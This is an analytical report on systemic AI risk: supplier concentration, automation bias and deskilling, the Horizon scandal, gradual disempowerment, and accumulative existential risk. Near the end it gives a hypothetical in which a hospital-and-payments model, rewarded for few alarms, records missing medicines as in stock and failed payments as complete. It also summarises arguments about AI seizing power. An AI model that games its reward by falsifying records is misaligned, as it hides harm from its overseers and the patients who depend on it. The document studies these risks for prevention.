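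The order applied to the models themselves, so a spare data centre could not have prevented this interruption. Customers needed a different model, and some had one. The order did not cover Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 or competitors' products. But a competitor based in the same country may be subject to the same government's decisions. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request. A British hospital that held contracts with both companies would still be exposed to the decisions of a single foreign government.

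The withdrawal is weak evidence of how much damage such an interruption would do, because both models were new and few organisations had had time to build essential services around them. The same order would be a much more severe test if hospitals and banks had been using the model for three years.

### What financial regulators have found

The most detailed evidence on shared AI suppliers comes from finance, because regulators already ask banks whom they depend on. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, listed dependence on outside suppliers and concentration among them as an AI-related vulnerability. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divided the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and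 the applications people use.

Chips are the most concentrated layer, but a chip shortage would probably do harm slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep working even if the leading chipmaker stopped production. A cloud or model failure can stop services within minutes. Some large technology companies now sell chips, cloud services and models together, so a bank that thinks it has three suppliers may depend on one company for all three.

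To judge the risk from relying on a supplier, the FSB considers market concentration along with how critical the service is, how easily customers could replace it, and how quickly they could recover it. If every bank used the same AI to write its staff newsletter, an outage would hardly matter even though the market would be highly concentrated. In 2025 the FSB found that financial institutions seemed to be making only limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

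British figures show how dependence has grown. The 2026 results are from the fourth Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), as summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The earlier figures are from the FSB.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
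| AI uses or systems supplied by third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | Not given | About 75% | 79% |

The rise in the middle row may be partly due to a change in wording. The 2024 figure is a share of all the model providers that firms named, while the 2026 figure covers providers of model APIs, the connections through which one company's software uses another's model. These shares count business relationships rather than the amount of work each one handles, so they could understate or overstate dependence on the biggest supplier.

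More worryingly, the 2026 results show that third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, meaning most important to their business. Firms also described many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. An untested plan may fail for mundane reasons, such as data in a format that the new supplier cannot read. The survey gives some reassurance about what AI is allowed to do, since only 2 per cent of the 196 firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 per cent expected to let agents make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

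By November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had warned that AI developments were deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The Bank also judged that the UK financial system had been resilient so far. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

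Regulators know much less about the risk that firms using the same models will make the same mistakes. The FSB surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that only a few collected data on whether AI was making firms' market decisions more alike. The FSB cites one early attempt to measure the effect of a shared model, a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and the volume and volatility of share trading. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for an outage to affect the market, though a change in trading is much less serious than a financial crisis.

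### Fewer systems or more?

A small hospital that runs its own servers may have one technician and nobody on duty at night. A large cloud company can afford a round-the-clock security team, spare data centres on several continents and engineers who have seen the same fault before. The FSB accepts that well-resourced suppliers can make financial institutions more resilient. Each extra supplier also gives a firm more to check, update and protect, and the FSB warns that a firm with too many may find its systems too complicated to manage.

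Whether this outweighs the danger of failing together depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Suppose each of the 100 hospitals replaced its own system, which fails independently one day in 100, with a shared system that fails at all of them one day in 1,000. The average number of hospital failures would fall from one a day to one every ten days. If harm were proportional to the number of simultaneous failures, the shared system would cause a tenth as much harm on average.

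But patients can go to the next town if one hospital loses its system, and they have nowhere to go if all 100 do. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, so that ten failures together do 100 times as much harm as one. The separate systems would cause about 2 units of harm a day on average, and the shared system would cause 10. To cause no more harm than the separate systems, the shared one would have to fail no more than about once in 5,000 days, which would make it 50 times as reliable as each hospital's own. A very good provider might achieve that. The square is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true relationship for AI in hospitals or banks.

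By this calculation, concentration is better for services that people can easily do without for a day, such as summarising meetings, while separate systems are better for services such as emergency calls, where a neighbour's working system is the main backup. Separate systems provide that backup only if the same fault doesn't affect them all. One power failure can shut down two models in the same data centre, and two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake even if they run in different data centres.

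Another option is to use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical settings so that others can run them. A hospital can keep a copy on its own machines and continue using it during a cloud outage or after the supplier withdraws the model. The copy may be less capable than the best commercial model, and the hospital has to secure and maintain it, but it may still be good enough as a backup.

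### What keeps an outage from becoming a catastrophe

The outages of 2024 and 2025 ended before most people ran out of anything essential. Many services can survive a short interruption because they have reserves, such as the stock on a shop's shelves, or can postpone work, such as routine operations in a hospital. The danger rises sharply when recovery takes longer than the reserves last. If a bank's customers carry enough cash for two days, a six-hour outage poses little danger to the bank, but a two-week outage is a serious threat.

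Suppliers can limit how far a failure spreads by releasing updates in stages. If a company sends an update to 1 per cent of its customers and waits a few hours, a fault like CrowdStrike's will affect only that 1 per cent. But the other 99 per cent keep the old software, along with any security holes the update was meant to close. AI may make this choice harder. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank of England expects better AI to require more frequent software updates at financial firms, and each update brings its own risk of disruption. If attackers can use AI to find a hole within hours, waiting even a day to test the repair becomes risky.

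Recovery also has to be possible without the system that failed. If an AI system runs both the electricity grid and the telephone network that engineers need to restart the grid, one failure cuts the power and prevents engineers from restoring it. Even a working backup may need people who remember how to operate it, and overreliance can erode that skill.

A failure can be repaired only after someone notices it. An outage is obvious, so repairs begin at once. But if the same model approves bad loans at 40 banks, the loans build up unnoticed until borrowers stop paying. Switching to a backup copy of the model would not help, because the copy would make the same mistakes. Similarly, if a widely used model were misaligned, its unwanted aim would be present wherever the model runs. The best protection against such hidden failures is to check results regularly against real outcomes, using people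 or methods that do not depend on the model.

The CrowdStrike failure came closest to society-wide harm, because it disrupted transport and healthcare for people who had never used the software. It was still far from catastrophic, even on the British government's national scale, which rates a nationwide power cut as catastrophic. An AI outage would probably reach that level only if it stopped power, water or payments across a country and also delayed their return. The UK officials' pathway to an existential threat goes further, with one company's model controlling several key systems at once. British banks and insurers increasingly buy their most important AI from outside suppliers, but few have given it that kind of control.

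## How does overreliance leave institutions unable to correct AI errors?

A second supplier helps a hospital only if someone notices that the first supplier's software is wrong and staff can do the work themselves during the switch. Overreliance makes both less likely, and it can affect a person, a profession or an institution. If one radiologist accepts the software's wrong reading of a scan, a colleague can catch the mistake, but few colleagues will be able to if radiologists in general have stopped reading scans unaided. A hospital that has arranged its staffing and budget around the software may have to keep using it even after someone has found the fault.

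### A person who accepts a wrong answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, but it also affects people who use language models.

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those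 who received unaltered advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model. The bad advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they were trained to evaluate it and free to ignore it. The trial cannot show whether they would have done better without AI, because everyone had access to it.

AI can make people more accurate overall and still lead them to accept some of its errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the medical sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected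 110 wrong answers, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been quicker to see support in a source. Trusting the citations was also reasonable as a general rule, although it failed when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer. On the questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9 per cent of the time when its sources appeared to support it and 65.8 per cent of the time when they did not.

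Estimates of how common automation bias is depend on what researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI to help estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3 per cent of all decisions. But the totals in both studies include many cases in which the AI was right.

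The effect looks much larger when researchers count only the cases in which the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The product was simulated, and its suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, which is probably far more often than a hospital would accept. The smaller effect measured across all cases is therefore a better guide to an ordinary day, but the larger one is more relevant if a faulty update makes the AI wrong about every case of a certain kind.

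The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* used a statistical classifier to compare notes by specialists who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. The classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But this result covers ordinary use as a whole, so it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

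### A profession that loses a skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for it in routine colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

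In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and then used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

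This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the fall remained when the team adjusted for age and sex. Busier doctors may also look less carefully, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The fall was 15.1 points for the five female doctors, but only 2.9 points for the 14 male doctors, which could be due to chance.

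Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the problem is more a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge, and may be easier to reverse. Scientific American reports that Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, takes the findings as a sign that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI. His concern is reasonable, but one study of 19 doctors is not enough to settle the question.

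The Polish figures also show how an institution could overlook such a loss. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. A manager who saw only these figures would conclude that AI was helping. But before the software arrived, the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations without AI. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be due to chance, so the study does not show that introducing AI made care worse overall. A manager would still need the earlier figures to check whether it had.

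Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, don't count it as a loss of power over one's life when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has gained access to GPS. That seems right as long as GPS works or a paper map is to hand, but losing a skill becomes dangerous when it was the only backup.

### Why people fail at a rare takeover

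A common safeguard is to let the machine do the work and have a person watch it, ready to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains what is wrong with this arrangement, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, including spotting and dealing with rare faults.

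People are bad at watching for rare faults. Even highly motivated people can pay close attention to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults for them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes a decision faster than a person could, using more information, the person cannot check it as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A doctor with a few minutes to review a language model's confidently worded diagnosis is in much the same position.

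Taking over is harder still, because an operator who has spent years watching may have lost the fine timing that the job requires. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but there is no time for it in an emergency. Since something has usually gone wrong when a person has to take over, the operator needs to be more skilled than average. The machine may also have been compensating for the problem, so that the operator couldn't see it until it was out of control.

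Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had previously run it by hand, and so relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. An institution's early experience with AI may therefore be misleading. A hospital that has used AI for three years might cope well with an outage because its doctors trained without AI, but the same hospital might cope badly after twenty years. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. It is hard to justify paying for that training when nothing has gone wrong for years.

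Her argument applies best to emergencies. A doctor who doubts an AI reading of a scan can usually wait an hour and ask a colleague, but this helps only if the colleague can read the scan without AI.

### The dependence loop

These problems can reinforce each other. Suppose a benefits agency's 500 assessors each decide 2,000 claims a year, or a million in total, and get 5 per cent wrong. The agency then buys an AI system that gets only 2 per cent wrong.

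1. **Good average performance.** The agency now makes 20,000 mistakes a year instead of 50,000, so it has every reason to keep the system.
2. **Less checking.** At first, assessors check every decision, but 98 checks in 100 find nothing. The agency cuts checking to one decision in 100.
3. **Fewer trained staff.** The agency needs only 50 assessors for checks and appeals, so it stops training new ones and lets the others go.
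4. **Errors found later.** The system wrongly rejects one unusual type of claim, 500 times a year. The assessors would once have seen all 500, but the sample contains about five. An assessor who has never decided such a claim by hand may not recognise the mistake.
5. **A higher cost of going back.** After three years, someone discovers the fault. There are 1,500 wrong rejections among 3 million decisions. Unless the records allow the agency to pick out the affected claims, it has to review them all, which would take the original 500 assessors three years and the remaining 50 thirty years.

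A million new claims also arrive every year, and 50 people can decide only 100,000 of them. The agency therefore has to keep using a system it knows is faulty while the supplier tries to repair it. The loop then starts again because the agency has even less time for checking and training.

Every decision in this example was defensible, and the agency still makes 30,000 fewer mistakes a year than before. But it has lost the ability to find and correct the mistakes that remain. It could have avoided this by spending some of its savings on extra assessors to decide a share of claims by hand, but it would have had to pay their salaries every year and would have seen the benefit only after a failure.

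Nobody has yet followed an institution through the whole loop with AI. The experiments with doctors support the claim that people resist errors less when advice seems reliable, and the Polish study tentatively supports the claim that they lose skill. The later steps rest on Bainbridge's reasoning and on what has happened with older software.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known British example involved accounting software rather than AI. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, a system supplied by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed and run local branches under contract, had to use it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated the figure as correct and demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. Many paid from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900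 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, most of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself.

Sub-postmasters were the most likely to notice that Horizon was wrong, but they had little power to prove it. They could not inspect the software, and Fujitsu, which supplied it, held the detailed records. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before using its records as evidence. After Parliament abolished this rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants then needed evidence of a fault to challenge the records, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

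The magazine Computer Weekly published several sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. The High Court did not rule that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls until December 2019, after 555 people had sued. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024. By June 2025 compensation had passed £1 billion. The public inquiry reported the following month that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Replacing the software has been difficult, and branches were still using a version of Horizon in 2025.

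Unlike in the imaginary benefits agency, Fujitsu's engineers knew about many of Horizon's bugs, and the Post Office could have investigated them much earlier. It had strong reasons not to, because admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on years of prosecutions. The case is therefore better evidence that an institution may refuse to check a system than that it may lose the ability to. Both problems could occur together with AI, particularly if nobody can explain why a model gave a certain answer.

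The harm from Horizon was limited to identifiable people, so it was ordinary rather than society-wide. Courts are supposed to be able to deal with ordinary harm, but for years they convicted people based on Horizon's figures. Even ordinary harm can continue for decades if the institution responsible for correcting a system's errors relies on that system.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of dependence from single institutions to whole societies. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, useful steps, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that such a slow loss would count as an existential catastrophe, which is a separate claim.

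They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people have explicit ways to influence them, such as voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need people to make and buy things, so they have to offer wages and goods that people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has a reason to educate children and to limit how badly he treats the population. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because one that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it.

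If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, the implicit pressure weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less need to listen to everyone else. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It might also have automated police and soldiers that would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

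Competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

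Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because their influence on each other can spread harm as easily as prevent it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

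Some early evidence suggests that people hand their judgement to AI, though it concerns individuals rather than institutions. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common was severe potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076 per cent. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

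The method measures potential harm more easily than actual harm. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the chatbot had written, appeared in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Another Claude model rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of a human rater's in over 95 per cent of cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

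In the study, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than usual. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect overreliance could therefore miss it or even encourage it. But the study does not show that economies or governments are becoming less responsive to people. Most use of Claude was for tasks such as software development, where conversations with this potential were very rare.

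### Do formal power and new checks answer the argument?

A serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that voters would still have their votes and shareholders would still own their companies. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Formal rights can evidently outlast the economic conditions that helped create them.

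Neither example fully tests the argument, though. Pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all its people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but worry that politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, so that voters choose people who no longer make the real decisions. Horizon is a small example of formal power going unused for years. Parliament could have intervened at any time, but most of its members had no reason to doubt the Post Office's account.

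Ownership is a weaker safeguard for most people than voting. An owner can sell a company or replace its managers without understanding its software, so ownership might well keep some people in control. But people who own very little would not be among them. If this objection is right, humanity as a whole would keep some power, but most people could still lose theirs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards disaster with little resistance. Real people organise, protest, change their minds about new technology and sometimes refuse to use it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present.

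Jedlička's criticism is partly right. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why resistance might fail, but gives no way to judge how often it would. However, the paper does consider resistance when it discusses checks and balances, so it omits less than Jedlička suggests. He also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke major social conflict before the technology arrives. People may well react, but they may do so too late or choose the wrong remedy.

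Institutions can also restore checks deliberately, and some methods help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious errors in three of six cases. The half who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of how reliable its advice was in each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the traffic light was based on ratings by three other language models, so it may fail when different models share a mistake. It also does not preserve the skill of working without AI.

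To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than set responses. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice prevents deskilling. After the software was introduced, its doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47 per cent, without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without AI nearly half the time did not prevent it.

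## Must an existential catastrophe be one event, or can harms accumulate?

Hospitals and government offices can lose the ability to correct AI errors over many years, without any single disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether such losses could add up to an existential catastrophe. In the usual scenario, a very capable AI system takes over in one overwhelming event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk. It contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

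Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". A sudden collapse caused by slowly accumulating harm would count. A bridge that has rusted for thirty years, for example, may collapse in seconds under an ordinary lorry, but the rust explains the collapse better than the lorry does. Greaves also treats an existential catastrophe as a type of event, though she notes that most of the loss comes afterwards, spread over the whole future.

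Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because the harm would build up over years, and nobody could name the day it became a catastrophe. It doesn't fit Ord's remark about a decisive event, but it does fit his definition, because humanity's potential would still be lost. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Bostrom's 2002 essay already included a slow "whimper", in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or its core values.

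Some writers don't separate accumulating harms that end in a critical event from those that lead to catastrophe without one. Chin defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event at the end, but the pathway Chin models, in which AI displaces workers, involves no sudden shock. The difference matters for prevention because averting a critical event gives people time to repair the underlying damage, which isn't an option when there is no such event to avert.

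### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect each other, to trace a failure through four stages. It starts with a small disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads along connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. It grows because other AI systems build on the wrong output, or because the effects feed back and strengthen their cause. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold at which a small push changes its behaviour completely.

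She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fake images and personalised propaganda have made it very hard to tell what is true. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

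Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail in the turmoil. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

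In the decisive version, one superintelligent system reaches almost every part of society, and each gain in power helps it gain more. The perfect storm instead involves many ordinary systems that each damage their own part of society, and the damage compounds where those parts are connected.

The scenario gives good reasons to think that a divided and impoverished society would suffer more from a blackout, but it is less convincing as an example of accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would probably be a catastrophe even for healthy societies. The scenario also doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. Survivors of such wars might rebuild within a century.

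### Harms that make each other worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a detailed story about the future. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales assumes a world much like today's, in which many governments and companies share power, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent tries to conquer the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other much worse, and that the result will be severe enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

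The claim about several kinds of harm is the easiest to accept. Bales's examples include cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. But single incidents have so far fallen well short of catastrophe. The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, for example, cost £92 million.

To support the claim about interaction, he describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's general ability to solve problems:

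- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Dealing with one harm uses up the money, staff and attention needed for the next. At its peaks, Covid left little spare capacity in Britain's health system.
- Rich people can buy protection, such as private healthcare, so those with the most power to act may have the least reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

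From there, Bales sees three routes to existential catastrophe. A few people or countries might gain extreme power and keep it. AI systems might come to make most important decisions while pursuing narrow interests or easily measured targets, such as economic output. Or AI might seize power, as in Carlsmith's argument. A takeover would be easier in a society that had already handed AI much of its power and could no longer organise a response. Accumulated harm could therefore make a decisive event more likely, so the decisive and accumulative views are compatible.

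Bales compares his work to the way NASA examines how a space mission might fail. He claims only that an AI polycrisis is plausible enough to explore, and says he has not shown that it is more likely than not. He sets aside most developments that could reduce the risk, such as AI that improves defences against hackers, or a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, so his argument can't support any particular probability. He calls the routes to existential catastrophe speculative, and they are the weakest part of the case.

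### Existential risk factors

War between great powers is a common example of what Ord calls an existential risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 2 per cent without such a war and 6 per cent with one, and that the chance of war is one in four. The total risk is then 3 per cent (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6), and preventing the war would reduce it to 2 per cent. The war would account for a third of the risk even if it killed only a small share of humanity, because it could lead countries to develop more dangerous weapons or to stop cooperating against pandemics.

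The perfect storm also fits this description, with distrust and unemployment as the risk factors and the final wars as the catastrophe. Whether accumulative risk is more than a collection of risk factors depends on how large the last shock has to be. If only a huge shock could destroy a weakened society, the erosion is a risk factor for that shock. If an ordinary shock could, as with the rusty bridge, the erosion is the main cause. Nobody knows which is true of today's societies.

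### A hypothetical case with all three drivers

Misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance could also combine. In a hypothetical country, 160 hospitals use the same AI model to track and order medicines, and most banks use it to process payments. Over ten years, the hospitals have let go of the staff who counted stock and placed orders by hand.

The developers then release an update. They have rewarded the model for a low number of alarms, hoping it would prevent problems, but it has learned to stop alarms from sounding by recording missing medicines as in stock and failed payments as complete. Unpaid wholesalers stop delivering, which makes the shortages worse.

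Nobody notices the problem for 21 days. Then medicines run out at all 160 hospitals, and engineers switch the model off. They can't tell which earlier version is safe, so it stays off for the 56 days it takes to hire and train people to do the work. The disruption lasts 77 days across 160 hospitals, or 12,320 hospital-days. The table shows how this total changes when one driver is absent.

| Driver removed | What happens | Hospital-days of disruption |
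|---|---|---|
| None | The fault spreads everywhere and nobody can take over | 160 × 77 = 12,320 |
| Misalignment | The model works as intended, but a six-hour outage still stops all 160 hospitals | 160 × 0.25 = 40 |
| Single point of failure | The hospitals use ten unrelated models, and the fault reaches only 16 of them | 16 × 77 = 1,232 |
| Overreliance | Staff notice the empty shelves after two days and take over a day later | 160 × 3 = 480 |

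The drivers do far less harm separately. A misaligned model at 16 well-staffed hospitals would cause 48 hospital-days of disruption. A six-hour outage of a shared model would cause 40, and an outage of the same length at a single supplier to 16 understaffed hospitals would cause 4. These add up to 92, less than a hundredth of the combined figure of 12,320, which is so much larger because the number of hospitals multiplies the number of days. Bales claims that AI harms in general might interact this way.

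Removing misalignment helps most in this example, but it leaves the country exposed to the next fault. If a foreign government ordered the supplier to withdraw the model, the hospitals would again need 56 days to train staff and lose 8,960 hospital-days. The benefit of using ten models might also be smaller than in the table, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

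Even with all three drivers present, this would not be an existential catastrophe. Patients would die and many people would struggle to buy food, so the harm would be society-wide and perhaps catastrophic. But other countries could send medicines, and after 77 days people would be doing the work again. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an existential argument must explain how the options for recovery become permanently unavailable. The paper expresses the risk that runs through a catastrophe as:

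Existential risk = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids the existential outcome. If p is 10 per cent and Q is 99 per cent, the existential risk is 0.1 per cent. Accumulated harm could increase this risk by making a catastrophe more likely and by making recovery less likely.

### Do societies adapt between shocks?

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like gradual disempowerment, leaves out the resistance that would slow the damage. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of social security, might absorb job losses that cause unrest elsewhere. Such differences seriously weaken a claim of existential risk, because a collapse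 that spared one large region would leave people who could rebuild.

Jedlička slightly overstates the omission, because Kasirzadeh draws accumulative risk as a zigzag line with partial recoveries, although her 2040 story contains none. She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But those economies largely recovered, so Covid is better evidence that shocks spread than that their effects are permanent.

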